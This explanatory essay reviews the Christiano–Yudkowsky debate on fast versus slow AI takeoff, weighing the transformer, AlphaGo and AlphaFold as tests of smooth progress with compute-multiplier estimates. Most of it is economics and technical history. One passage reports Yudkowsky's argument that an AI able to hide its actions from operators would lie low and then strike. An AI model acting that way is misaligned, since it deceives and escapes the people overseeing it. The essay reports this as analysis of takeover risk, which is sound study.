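# Paul Christiano on the transformer and smooth AI progress

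## The 2018 argument for continuous AI progress

The transformer is a neural network design that researchers at Google published in 2017, and almost every large language model since then has used it. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who have both worked for years on the risks of advanced AI, disagree about how important it was. Christiano sees it as one improvement among many in a field that was already improving every year. Yudkowsky has cited it as a case where a single idea was the key. The disagreement matters to them because both use the past to guess at the future. If even the best-known idea in modern AI barely changed the rate of progress, then very powerful AI will probably arrive after years of slightly weaker AI that has already upended the economy, but it could arrive with hardly any warning if single ideas can create entirely new abilities.

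Christiano trained as a theoretical computer scientist, worked at OpenAI on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend) and left to found a nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and expects advanced AI to kill everyone. In 2008 he debated the speed of AI progress with the economist Robin Hanson, who expected gradual change over decades. Scott Alexander, who summarised the later debate in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), describes Christiano as Hanson's successor, though a gradualist only by comparison.

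The two views call for different preparations. Alexander points out that if the change is gradual, people will see it coming. They can test AI systems that are slightly below human level and win government support, though no single actor will have control. If the change is sudden, the conventional view shortly beforehand will still be that transformative AI is thirty years away, and safety methods will have to work without trial and error.

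### From the LSTM to the transformer

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word of a text. Before 2017 the leading kind was the LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network. It reads one word at a time and updates its memory, a fixed-size block of numbers, after each word. To use information from the start of a paragraph, the network has to preserve it through every update in between. Because it has to read the words in order, it also can't make full use of chips that can do thousands of calculations at once.

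Attention avoids the memory problem. For each position in the text, the network computes a score for every position available to it, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the information at those positions. In the transformer, position i has a query vector qᵢ, and every position j has a key vector kⱼ and a value vector vⱼ. The weight on j is proportional to exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d), where d is the number of components in each query or key vector, and the output is the weighted sum of the values. The network can therefore use information from the top of a page directly when it processes a word at the bottom. Researchers had added attention to recurrent translation networks a few years before 2017. The transformer uses attention without recurrence, so in training it can process all positions of a passage at the same time.

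That speed matters because models improve with more training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. The transformer made it practical to use far more compute. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, is a transformer with about a hundred times as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as its predecessor, GPT-2. In 2021, Christiano proposed also using compute to compare ideas, by measuring how much less of it a new method needs to do what the old method did.

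### The doubling test

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) addressed an old disagreement about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from modest economic effects to transforming the world. Some futurists expected a fast takeoff, with a breakthrough within a small group, while others expected a slow takeoff, with a continuous acceleration spread across many actors. To make the disagreement testable, Christiano predicted "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and an eight-year doubling before the first two-year one. A takeoff is slow, or continuous, if it meets this condition and fast otherwise.

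"Slow" is a strange word for this, since world output now takes about 25 years to double. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, compares the test with the definitions in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, where a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries and a fast one minutes to days. Most of what Christiano calls slow would be moderate by Bostrom's definitions.

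The post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* works through an example in which AI can substitute perfectly for human workers, so total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling begins when AI output equals human output, because the total then goes from 2 units (1 human, 1 AI) to 4 (1 human, 3 AI). Four years earlier, AI output was 1/81 of that level, so AI growth alone nearly doubles the total over those four years, and ordinary human growth takes it past double. This takeoff narrowly passes the test, although AI output goes from negligible to three times human output in five years. If AI output instead grows tenfold a year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output is only an eighth of human output, and the economy has grown far too little in the previous four years to pass.

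In a comment on the published 2021 debate, Christiano gave about a 30% chance to a fast takeoff by this test, and 10–20% to the more extreme world that Yudkowsky describes. He had also thought that failing the test would be unprecedented. A reader pointed out that AI Impacts had found two such cases in one dataset, from around the time of the agricultural revolution, where output doubled without first doubling over an interval four times as long. Christiano agreed that he had been wrong, though he was sceptical of the underlying numbers.

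Yudkowsky rejects economic output as a measure of AI progress. He expects regulation and slow adoption to keep AI's effects out of the output figures, so that the world economy grows by about 5% a year until an AI kills everyone. If he is right, Christiano's prediction fails and people watching economic growth get no warning.

### The premises and the first objections

Four claims carry the essay's case for slow takeoff:

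1. Before there is an incredibly intelligent AI, "we will probably have a slightly worse AI".
2. The slightly worse AI would already "radically transform the world", with economic growth and military power almost as great.
3. People who build AI will be optimising for usefulness, so usefulness will rise steadily.
4. Past AI applications had "a relatively small loading on key-insights", and they are the closest analogies to AGI (AI with general, human-level ability). There is no good reason to expect a "secret sauce", an ingredient without which nothing works.

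Christiano's own short version of the argument, *arguments about fast takeoff* (2018), relies on fewer claims. He wrote that "it's easier to build a crappier version of something" and that the crappier version would have almost as big an impact. He thought this reasoning had a great track record, with nuclear weapons the biggest exception. The claims about usefulness and key insights are meant to explain why AI should not be another exception.

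Yudkowsky went through the essay passage by passage on September 14, 2021, and then argued with Christiano directly. MIRI (2021) published the transcript that November. Yudkowsky grants that precursors exist, but objects that one can always find them afterwards. A slightly worse version can come first without helping anyone understand the years before the big event. An hour before the first nuclear pile went critical at the University of Chicago, there was a pile that was almost critical. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but those did not fly at a fifth of the speed.

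Christiano replied that he had no strong view on whether some earlier system would contain 90% of the technology. He cared about what earlier systems could do. If an AI could improve itself to overwhelming power in a day, he argued, there would have been one years earlier that could do it in a month, and that one would have got there first. This makes the premise more than trivial, but it also assumes the point in dispute. Hardly anyone doubts that a worse version usually comes first, but the two men were arguing about whether it comes years earlier and can do practically the same thing.

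Yudkowsky's more serious objection is to the inference that a slightly worse AI would transform the world almost as much. He argues that 95% of the technology need not bring even 10% of the impact. No cryptocurrency appeared a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. An AI has reason to lie low if it can hide 95% of what it does from its operators, but reason to strike if it can hide everything.

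He also used the nuclear pile as a model of AI that improves AI. Each generation of neutrons is k times as large as the last, so after n generations the number of neutrons has multiplied by kⁿ. A 0.2% change in k can determine whether the reaction dies out or runs away: over 10,000 generations, the number shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its original size if k is 0.999, but grows about 22,000-fold if k is 1.001.

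Christiano was unimpressed by Bitcoin, which he thought was small even compared with the AI industry of 2021. He estimates that human researchers double the efficiency of AI methods roughly every year. Once AI does most of the research, he expects the doubling time to fall to about six months and then keep shrinking. He expects AI to be about as fast as human researchers when it overtakes them, because if it were far faster, a slower predecessor would already have overtaken them. Alexander found this more convincing than the nuclear pile analogy. He saw nothing in AI research that corresponds to neutron loss, and he thought Yudkowsky needed a giant gap between tools that help a little and AI that does everything, without much evidence that the gap exists.

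Christiano granted that his answer requires people to use the slower predecessor. He thought a hard takeoff was very likely if people refused to let AI speed up AI research, or were unable to, and then one day became willing.

### Chimps and humans

Christiano considers human evolution the best argument against his view. Yudkowsky estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's technology but nowhere near 10% of humans' impact on the world. Alexander adds that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkey to chimp and again from chimp to human, but only the second increase led to anything like spaceships. If the 500 million years since the Cambrian are scaled to the history of AI since 1955, the seven million years between chimps and humans become about one year, which would be a fast takeoff. Alexander acknowledges that this comparison is forced.

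Christiano replied with the premise about usefulness. Natural selection did not reward chimps for doing science, making technology or accumulating culture, so simple changes that would have made them far better at these things could go unused for a very long time. Christiano wrote that evolution moves continuously on the narrow measure that selection acts on, but can move extremely fast on others. AI developers, by contrast, will select for usefulness directly. Alexander compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it finally opens one, sales go from nearly nothing to millions overnight, which can only happen to a firm that did not care about profit. In *arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano went further, arguing that an AI counterpart of the chimp, once people had optimised it for usefulness, would look nothing like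 a chimp and could almost certainly have given its owner a decisive advantage in the world of 2018.

Yudkowsky partly agreed, saying that the curve should look at least somewhat different when people are aiming for generality. But he argued that chimps are nearly useless because they are not general, regardless of what was being selected for. Human brains evolved to chip flint and outwit other humans, yet they turned out to be able to design nuclear plants. Evolution produced them by adding rather few genes to something like a chimp. So in some parts of the space of possible designs, a small change brings a great deal of ability, and AI research might come across one of them too. He called the reply that AI developers and evolution have different aims an argument from ignorance, a way to dismiss the counterexample and go back to assuming smoothness.

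Yudkowsky and Christiano returned to their disagreement that November, using an analogy about animal speed. Humans were slower than cheetahs until very late in their history, so an investor who wanted faster animals, even one free to copy any other species, would have envied falcons and ignored humans until then. Yudkowsky suggested that general AI might attract little money for the same reason, while investors improved machines that were already profitable. Christiano thought running speed was the wrong comparison. He wanted to know when AI would start to replace the people who design better robots, and he expected even a mediocre general AI to be spectacularly valuable for that work years before any AI could take over the world.

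Christiano's argument is stronger here, though it gets him less than he might like. The evolutionary record shows that a jump is possible. It provides little evidence about how often jumps occur when somebody rewards usefulness at every step, because nobody was doing that during evolution. But discounting a counterexample is not evidence of smooth progress, which has to come from technologies that people were trying to improve.

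### Secret sauce, and why the transformer is a test

Christiano thought history supported him here. Technologies that depend on one missing ingredient seemed uncommon to him, and he asked believers in fast takeoff for their best examples. Yudkowsky offered several: chimps and humans again, fission weapons, the Wright brothers' wind tunnel, and two DeepMind systems, the Go program AlphaGo and the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold 2. He responded to the sentence about AI's small loading on key insights by asking, "Transformers as the key to text prediction?"

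The transformer is the most awkward item on the list for Christiano. He had already conceded nuclear weapons as an exception, and he had an answer on evolution. He could attribute AlphaGo to a large lab moving into a game where individual programmers had set the state of the art (the best result so far). The transformer is harder to explain this way because better translation was plainly worth having, several well-funded groups were competing on shared tests, and the new ingredient can be identified and dated. If AI depends little on key insights, scores on those tests should have kept improving at about the old rate when the transformer was introduced, whereas a secret sauce should have produced a discontinuity, a jump worth several years of progress at the earlier rate. Christiano can still reply that language modelling was a small field at the time.

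Yudkowsky asked Christiano whether adding transformers to the graphs of error against model size would make them jump in an interesting way. Christiano said, "Not really". Transformers helped significantly on the tasks of the day, but he did not think the gain was huge compared with making models bigger or with other design improvements already under way. He added that he had only one such graph in mind, so this was partly a prediction about what a closer look would show. Yudkowsky was unwilling to settle the question with such graphs because, he said, the technology that ends the world might begin without any big jump on existing tasks and scale much faster on some task that was not yet popular.

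## Why single ideas should matter less as a field grows

Christiano doubts that the next AI system will owe much to any single insight, because the field keeps growing. In the September 2021 debate, he and Yudkowsky agreed that they differed over whether AGI will be more like an innovation or an industry. Yudkowsky imagines one group building something that works for the first time, while Christiano imagines something like semiconductors, where many people each contribute a small improvement and the technology gets better fairly steadily. Christiano accepts that innovations happen, but he thinks they "start small and then become more industry-like as they scale up". In his view, by the time a technology can transform the world, too many people are working on it for one idea to make much difference.

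### Prototypes, easy gains and copies

Three claims support this view: new ideas start as weak prototypes, crowded fields have already used up the easy gains, and rivals soon match a lead. Christiano never combined them into a single argument. He defended the first two repeatedly, but the third goes beyond what he wrote, generalising from a few remarks in the debate.

Christiano wrote in the comments on the debate that a new idea is usually "worse than the previous thing" at first and takes work to catch up. In a small field nobody pays attention until it has overtaken the state of the art, but in a big field people notice earlier and invest heavily while it is still behind. An observer can then plot the old method and the faster-improving new one and estimate when they will cross. He thought solar power, digital computers and early cars had all followed this pattern. One reader drew the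 opposite lesson from cars, arguing that bad cars attracted little money, which left more room for rapid improvement once they were good enough to replace horses. Christiano's argument works only if people invest before the crossover, which is why the size of the field matters so much to him.

New ideas also borrow from old ones. Christiano summed up the history of the transformer as "take the LSTM out of the LSTM with attention". He similarly said that deep networks became trainable through an accumulation of methods from different groups, such as residual connections (which let signals skip layers) and batch normalisation (which keeps the numbers inside a network in a workable range). Yudkowsky thought there was one big insight behind these methods, but he acknowledged that it had taken time to produce results and that this history didn't strongly support either man's view.

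Christiano argues that in a crowded field "the projects at sota [state of the art] have picked the low hanging fruit". A single project may improve enormously when its programmers learn about batch normalisation, but the leading projects already use it. A team can make giant improvements if it is large relative to all earlier work on the problem. A small team might get lucky or be much smarter than everyone else, but that becomes less likely as the field grows. Christiano thought even language modelling was not very competitive in 2021, when the effort going into it was three to four orders of magnitude smaller than the semiconductor industry's. He expected far more people to be working on anything close to transformative AI.

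Christiano estimated that Nvidia was selling its AI chips at a tenfold markup, and Yudkowsky asked how such a lead could exist in the world Christiano described. Christiano replied that the lead had not been worth much until recently and probably wouldn't last, since Google had very quickly caught up with its own chips. But he admitted he had expected Google to compete harder for Nvidia's customers. On DeepMind's AlphaFold, Christiano asked whether there was an open-source copy and offered to bet on how well it performed. Yudkowsky answered that "it is enormously easier to do what's already been done", and Christiano agreed. The people who made the copy had known roughly what DeepMind did.

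This is the weakest of the three claims. If a lab finds a way to train the same model with a tenth of the compute, the state of the art jumps even if everyone else copies the method within a month. Copying affects who benefits from the jump and for how long. Copying also takes time, which Yudkowsky doesn't expect rivals to have once an AI can improve itself.

### How large a gain would be surprising

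Christiano compares ideas by their compute multiplier. A 10x idea is one that the old method needs ten times as much training compute to match. In rough estimates he gave on September 24, 2021, he considered AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and set off the deep learning boom, a much bigger win than the transformer, and he expected later wins to keep shrinking. He said that within a few years he would be very surprised by a clever idea that helped more than spending four times as much on compute. In machine translation, he thought expected gains were already below 10x and falling. He expected the same in other fields once they were as crowded, and gains below 2x for transformative tasks. He warned that he knew very little about translation. He also accepted that the transformer itself had gained more than 4x there, so his thresholds were predictions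 about later ideas.

Christiano defined an innovation as an idea that takes little work to find compared with all the work already done on the problem. A successful idea that a startup spent $100 million on would count if the whole field had spent $10 billion. He would be more surprised by an idea that reached the old state of the art with a tenth of the compute than by one whose results the old method couldn't match with ten times as much, because most methods work badly far beyond the scale they were designed for.

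Yudkowsky tested these thresholds on a hypothetical case. In 2023 DeepMind releases a translation program that is about as good as a human and that people can use to chat with a contractor in Indonesia. DeepMind also publishes a graph showing that the program matches the previous state of the art with a twelfth of the training compute. A nitpicker might object that the earlier system was a year old and lacked another recent improvement. Christiano had just said that it would be "a significant strike against Paul" if DeepMind beat Google Brain, Google's own AI lab, by 10x on translation the following year. In the hypothetical case, he would still want to know how good Google's translation was by then, and whether the product's market was large compared with the cost of developing it. He thought chat with contractors would easily qualify. If DeepMind published no such graph, he would estimate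 how much a tenfold larger model normally helps and compare that with DeepMind's margin over its competitors.

The year-old comparison matters because ordinary progress also reduces the compute needed. If efficiency normally improves by a factor g each year, an idea with multiplier m equals log m / log g years of progress. Suppose efficiency triples every year through about ten gains of 1.12x each (1.12^10 is about 3.1). The table also includes a slower field where efficiency doubles each year, which is Christiano's estimate for AI.

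| Compute multiplier | Years of progress if efficiency triples yearly | Years if it doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 4x | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 10x | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| 100x | 4.2 | 6.6 |

In the faster field, a 4x idea would be hard to see on a graph that covers a decade, while a 100x idea would be a discontinuity at either rate. A year of ordinary progress there would account for 3x of DeepMind's hypothetical 12x gain and leave 4x for the new idea, which is right at Christiano's threshold.

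A real case came up within weeks. EfficientZero, a system announced that autumn, learned to play Atari games from only 100,000 frames. By one outside estimate, DeepMind's earlier system, MuZero, would have needed about four times as many. Yudkowsky said that, if true, this falsified Christiano's view as applied to the AI of the day. Christiano guessed that the previous two years had brought gains of about 4x and 2x on the same problem, so another 4x wasn't astonishing. Few people had been working on it, and he doubted that DeepMind had designed MuZero to learn from so little data. He would have been really surprised if the paper had proved crucial for robotics, where well-funded teams were already at work. This is a fair answer, but it means that nobody can count a 4x gain against his view without first establishing how many people were working on the problem.

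### Go and protein folding

AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016. Yudkowsky regards this as a clear break in trend. Christiano compared it with progress from 1980 to 2015, when Go programs improved by about one stone (the unit of handicap in Go) a year. He converted this to about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. The best programs of 2012 played like strong amateurs. The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was four or five stones better, and one of those stones came from using more computing power during play. That was close to four years of normal progress.

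AlphaZero, a successor that learned by playing against itself, was much further from the trend. Christiano first put it about five years ahead of the nearest competition. He then recalculated using Elo ratings. AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above the programs of 2012, or 16 years of progress at 200 points a year. Only five years had passed, so it was 11 years ahead of schedule. He subtracted at least two years for extra hardware and some more because self-play exaggerates rating gaps, which left seven to nine years. His final best guess was about ten, which he agreed was "just a lot bigger than 5". He also said he had understated how much of the jump happened before the match against Lee Sedol.

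Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had picked stones as the unit afterwards because they made the jump look small, but Christiano pointed out that his graph was older than AlphaGo. Still, someone who had trusted that graph would have been badly wrong about the timing. In *Superintelligence*, published in 2014, Bostrom noted the same steady improvement and suggested that programs might beat the human world champion in about a decade. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol two years later. Yudkowsky, however, overstated the surprise. He remembered that expert forecasters had given AlphaGo a 20% chance in that match, but a reader found that two forecasting sites had both put it at about 65% just beforehand, when forecasters already knew about the win over Fan Hui.

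Christiano attributed AlphaGo's success to the fact that hardly anyone had worked on Go before DeepMind, which then used far more compute than any earlier project. He thought AlphaGo added neural networks to existing Go algorithms in almost the most obvious way. He argued that nobody should expect a newcomer to repeat that success with AGI if it has to compete with an industry that has already spent trillions of dollars on research.

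AlphaFold is harder to explain this way, because biologists did want to know the shapes of proteins. Christiano counted it as weak evidence against his view and thought its multiplier was, if anything, bigger than the transformer's. He predicted that DeepMind had put a lot of people on it compared with the other teams in the protein-folding competition. Yudkowsky guessed that DeepMind had about 20 deep learning researchers on it, and that the best previous team had one to three less impressive ones. So both thought DeepMind had the larger team, but they disagreed about how much its size mattered. Yudkowsky would not have been surprised to learn that DeepMind had used 1,000 times as much compute, but he didn't believe the smaller team could have got anywhere near AlphaFold 2 with the same compute, because in his view it would not have thought of doing it DeepMind's way.

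A commenter on the debate pointed out that the prediction depends on where one draws the boundary of a field, a problem that also arises with Go, Atari and protein folding. Powered flight was not crowded when the Wright brothers began, but flight in general, including balloons and airships, was fairly crowded. After a fast takeoff, a defender of Christiano could say that AI had been crowded but "Technology X", the idea that made the difference, had not. Christiano replied that people could draw the boundary as widely as they liked. He would be surprised if a neglected technology suddenly overtook the best methods for anything people care about a lot, even something as general as making money. This happens, but he thinks it accounts for a minority of progress. He estimated that big jumps account for roughly 10% of progress in computer algorithms, measured on a logarithmic scale.

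That reply makes his view testable but makes AlphaGo less relevant to it. Go was a small field, so the ten-year jump fits his rule. The jump is still poor evidence for the rule, because he needs a record of large fields without such jumps.

### Do other technologies tell us anything about AI?

Yudkowsky thinks the search for such a record is misguided. He argues that nobody could have predicted the Wright Flyer by studying the travel industry. He expects AGI to arrive in the same way, with causes but not as the climax of a long trend. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI timelines and took part in the debate, answered that the first flight had little immediate effect on travel. Christiano expects smooth progress in things that many people are trying to improve, such as the cost of travelling a mile, and almost nobody in 1903 was competing over how high a machine could fly. In her account of his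 view, AI has already had its equivalent of the first flight, and the long period of investment and improvement is under way.

Yudkowsky also objected that, after a certain point, more compute stops improving a method and progress has to wait for a new idea. If so, a compute multiplier can be meaningless, because no amount of compute would make the old method perform as well as the new one. He expected AGI to need at least one more big insight, and perhaps two to four. Christiano replied that people who scale a method up usually find the many small changes that keep it working. He conceded that a case where adding layers stops helping and then a clever idea "makes crazy stuff happen" would be evidence for Yudkowsky's view.

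Rob Bensinger of MIRI asked why anyone should look at ships and bridges. He argued that an algorithm that can do science as well as a human on modest hardware either exists or doesn't, and he couldn't see why ships would get bigger more smoothly in a universe without one. Carl Shulman, a researcher who broadly sides with Christiano, replied that past progress is informative about ideas. With thousands or millions of people contributing, progress, including in computer science, has been smooth enough for the law of large numbers to be a good first approximation. When a year's progress is the sum of many independent gains, good and bad luck mostly cancel, and a hundred times as many gains make the total about ten times steadier in relative terms. Shulman already expected AI to speed up its own development. He considered a sudden leap from one algorithm at the same moment a "separate, additional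 miracle" and lowered its probability for that reason.

His argument fails if a few ideas are worth more than all the others together. Another commenter made this point about technology in general, saying that breakthroughs can be rare and still account for most of the impact. To find out how often large jumps occur, AI Impacts examined 38 technological trends. It found ten events that caused large discontinuities and held up under scrutiny, and AlexNet was not among them. The team had deliberately looked for trends that might contain jumps, so its results don't give a base rate. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to estimate the frequency without that bias and got 24%. Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, thought the figure for AI should be much lower, perhaps 5% before allowing for doubts about the reasoning. He said nuclear weapons depended on entirely new physics, which gave people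 a reason to expect a jump in advance, and he saw nothing comparable in AI.

Even if the rate were 24%, smooth progress would be the normal case, but jumps would be far too common to rule out. Some of the jumps also fit Christiano's explanation better than others. The Paris Gun of the First World War fired shells about 40 kilometres high, six times the previous record, but height was of little use to an army and the gun achieved little. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic is harder for him to explain, because people cared a great deal about crossing the ocean quickly. Aeroplanes had been improving for years without affecting the record for crossing time, since none could fly far enough, and the first one that could was already much faster than any ship. Crossing times alone would have given no warning of the jump, but someone who also tracked the range of aircraft could have anticipated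 it.

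## How big a jump the transformer was

Christiano's estimate of the transformer's gain grew about thirtyfold in three days. On September 21, 2021, he guessed that an LSTM with up-to-date normalisation and similar fixes lagged about 3x behind transformers on language modelling. When Yudkowsky asked whether the two converged at large enough scales, Christiano thought careful initialisation and normalisation would probably let the LSTM keep up for longer. He later rejected the change from LSTMs to transformers as an example of a surprising innovation because its effect wasn't that big, but added that he would be surprised if a change like that made a method scale when it hadn't before.

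On September 24 Christiano named his 4x threshold for surprise, and Yudkowsky asked whether the transformer would have passed it in 2017. Christiano first guessed that it probably wouldn't have. He then looked at the translation results in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer et al., 2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, and read them as a gain of roughly 100x for English to German and 10x for English to French.

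Christiano granted that the giant gains were evidence against his view, writing "So I guess lesson learned," but he still forecast that later gains would be smaller. He said there were many data points and some definitely went against him. If random teams of 10 to 20 people were getting 100x gains over the state of the art as transformative AI approached, that would be very far from the world he expected.

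The concession weakens his view more than AlphaGo does, because translation was useful, Google already had a product, and the transformer paper had only eight authors. Christiano's best defence is that people took translation less seriously in 2016 than in 2021, which left room for a large gain. That may be right, but it is an after-the-fact explanation.

### Attention without recurrence

Christiano says the transformer came about when somebody took the LSTM out of an LSTM with attention, which is close to what the papers describe. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014), Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio suspected that the fixed-size memory of early neural translators was a bottleneck. They added attention, which let the network search the source sentence for the parts relevant to each new word. Their system translated English to French about as well as the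 best system using the older, phrase-based statistical approach.

According to Vaswani and colleagues, attention was an integral part of good sequence models by 2017, but it was nearly always used with a recurrent network. Other researchers had used self-attention, in which the positions of a single text attend to one another, for reading comprehension and summarisation. Several groups had also avoided reading words in order by building translation models from convolutions, which process all positions in parallel.

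The transformer's designers still had to solve some problems. Without recurrence, the network has no information about word order, so they added a signal for each position, made from sine and cosine waves. Averaging over many positions blurs detail, so they ran eight attention operations in parallel. They took residual connections and layer normalisation from earlier work. A drawback of the design is that the computation in a self-attention layer grows with the square of the text's length.

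The transformer had close precursors, as Christiano's argument requires. When he asked Yudkowsky whether transformers, or attention added to LSTMs, were a big insight, Yudkowsky found it hard to judge and then answered no. But close precursors don't limit the gain, because removing one part from a familiar design can save a great deal of compute even if it is a small step for the researchers.

### Rechecking the translation results

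Yudkowsky advised Christiano to have somebody check the surprising figure. After MIRI published the debate, a reader checked it and concluded that the paper didn't support a 10x to 100x speedup very well. Depending on his method, he got anything from no speedup to over 300x. Every method had obvious problems and showed a massive gap between the French and German results.

Vaswani and colleagues trained a small "base" transformer and a "big" one, and listed their scores and training compute beside those of earlier systems. The scores are in BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches human ones. Some of the earlier systems were ensembles, which combine several separately trained models. The ratios below are calculated from the paper's numbers.

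| Task and transformer | BLEU | Earlier system (BLEU) | Earlier system's compute relative to the transformer's |
|---|---|---|---|
| German, base | 27.3 | Best single model (26.03) | 6x |
| German, base | 27.3 | Best ensemble (26.36) | 23x |
| French, big | 41.8 | Best single model (40.56) | 5x |
| French, big | 41.8 | Best ensemble (41.29) | 52x |
| French, base | 38.1 | Best single model (40.56) | 36x, but the transformer scored lower |

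In the first four rows the transformer also translated better, so the old method would have needed even more compute to match it. But an ensemble may use compute inefficiently. If one larger model of the old kind could have done as well with less compute, the ensemble rows exaggerate the gain. The reader said his scepticism would weaken a lot if ensembling had been better than scaling for the older models. The last row is not a speedup, because the transformer used less compute but translated worse, which doesn't show how much compute it would need for the same quality.

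A better method is to find when in its training the transformer matched the old system. Hernandez and Brown (2020) did this for English-to-French translation in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They estimated that the big transformer matched Google's 2016 translation system about 68% of the way through training. Training the Google system took 1.4×10²⁰ operations and the transformer's full run took 2.3×10¹⁹, so the transformer needed about 9x fewer operations to reach the same performance (1.4×10²⁰ / (0.68 × 2.3×10¹⁹)). Compared with Seq2Seq, a translation system from 2014, they estimated that it needed 61x fewer.

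The 9x figure supports Christiano's reading for French. It is a fairer measure of the transformer itself than the 61x figure, which covers three years of progress, because Google's 2016 system already used attention. Dividing 61 by 9 suggests a gain of nearly 7x between 2014 and 2016, or 2.6x a year, and at that rate 9x is a bit more than two years of progress. This estimate is rough because the two comparisons use different levels of translation quality, but it suggests that the transformer's gain was well above Christiano's 4x threshold and hardly large enough to be a discontinuity.

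### Would there have been a GPT-3 without it?

The strongest objection to Christiano is about what happened after 2017. A commenter on the debate, apparently the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, asked why the change from LSTMs to transformers didn't count. He wrote that hardly anyone had seen an LSTM with more than 100 million parameters, because beyond that size making them larger stopped helping much. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters. He pointed to a graph from OpenAI's 2020 work on scaling laws (fitted curves that relate a model's error to its size, data or compute), in which the LSTMs fall behind as the models grow. Christiano had said that a case very close to this one would surprise him.

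Christiano answered that a graph like that wouldn't produce a fast takeoff if the old method stalled at the scale where people were already doing research. He agreed that there would be a hard takeoff if existing methods stalled at 10²⁵ operations while people did AGI research with 10³⁰, and a new idea then brought a gain of more than 10x. He didn't think the transformer was an example of this.

Gwern replied that transformers were a clean break from recurrent networks, which were not "a tweak or two away" from them. The longer people had gone without transformers, he argued, the more unused compute there would have been for them to exploit. He thought that in a world without transformers, OpenAI would have spent $10 million on a recurrent GPT-3 that failed, and researchers would have carried on with models below 100 million parameters and called the field mature. He thought one could observe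 this counterfactual "by simply looking", since no recurrent network had continued the trend.

Christiano didn't think anybody could observe the size of the jump through a counterfactual, because it depends on what other researchers would have tried instead. He also wanted to know which counterfactual Gwern meant. Attention with LSTMs was already popular before 2017, so Gwern could have meant a history where attention never caught on, or one where everybody used it but nobody thought of self-attention. Christiano found some of these histories too implausible to be interesting. He preferred to judge transformers by their actual impact, which he agreed was large.

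I think each of them is right about a different question. Researchers stopped looking for ways to scale up recurrent networks once they had something better, so the absence of a recurrent GPT-3 is weak evidence that nobody could have built one. But Christiano made two claims, that no single idea matters very much and that progress stays smooth. His example with 10²⁵ and 10³⁰ operations supports only the second.

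That defence also depends on budgets. GPT-3 used about 3×10²³ operations, some 14,000 times as many as the big translation transformer of 2017. Researchers raised their spending over three years as the results improved; they didn't already have that much compute sitting idle in 2017. Christiano accepted that AI compute had grown rapidly from a tiny base, and that a modest idea could make spending rise very rapidly if little of the world's compute was going into AGI research. He expected most of the feasible increase to be over by the time transformative AI was near.

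### A gain that grows with compute

Gwern's objection also shows why a single multiplier can mislead. Suppose a model's error, above a minimum that no model can get below, falls as C^(−a) for the transformer and C^(−b) for the LSTM. C is training compute relative to a starting point where the two do equally well. If the LSTM needs M times as much compute to match the transformer, then

(M·C)^(−b) = C^(−a), so M = C^(a/b − 1).

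Gwern took his exponents from a 2021 study of speech models by Droppo and Elibol, with a = 0.197 and b = 0.167. These give M = C^0.18. At the starting point the transformer has no advantage. At C = 36,400, which is roughly GPT-3's compute divided by that of the speech models, the multiplier is about 6.6, and at C = 10 billion it is about 60. These numbers are only an illustration, because language may scale differently. Gwern expected the transformer's actual advantage to be larger, since the speech models were already close to their minimum error.

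With these exponents, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by only 1.5. An idea like this would look unremarkable in a small experiment when it was new, and its benefit would then grow for as long as people bought more compute. On a graph, it would look like several years of somewhat faster progress. That fits Christiano's prediction of smooth progress, although all of the speedup would come from one idea.

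### Later measurements on language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used published results to estimate the gain from the transformer. They collected about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023, of which 103 were transformers, and their scores on standard collections of text. They then fitted a scaling law in which the transformer reduces the error above the minimum by a fixed percentage, and the best fit was 4.6%. Because error falls so slowly with compute, that reduction is equivalent to using 7.2 times as much compute, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.3 to 45.7 times. They equate this with nearly two years of algorithmic progress.

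This result supports Christiano on smoothness, though 7.2x is more than twice his original guess. Ho and colleagues also compared the rate of progress before and after several dates. Progress looked much faster after the start of 2017 than before, but the other dates made little difference. They found no strong evidence of a drastic speedup, though they acknowledge that their data could have missed a smaller one. The larger problem is that a fixed percentage can't easily capture a gain that grows with scale. Their estimate rises only from 6.6x at 10²² operations to 7.2x at 10²⁵, mostly because of the formula they chose. They note that they could be understating the transformer's importance if it also made spending more on compute productive.

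Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this directly by training both kinds of network on the same web text. The transformers had from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs up to 20.5 million, and the researchers tuned the learning rates separately for each kind. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The fitted exponents were 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the formula above becomes M = C^0.39, and a tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 2.4.

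Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate these curves and get a gain of about 77x at 2017 compute levels. At 2023 levels, they get 352x for an early transformer design trained according to the scaling advice of the time. When they undid four improvements made to the transformer since 2017, the exponent hardly changed. Most of the other changes they tested were worth less than 2x each. They conclude that progress is "more punctuated than smooth exponential trends would suggest".

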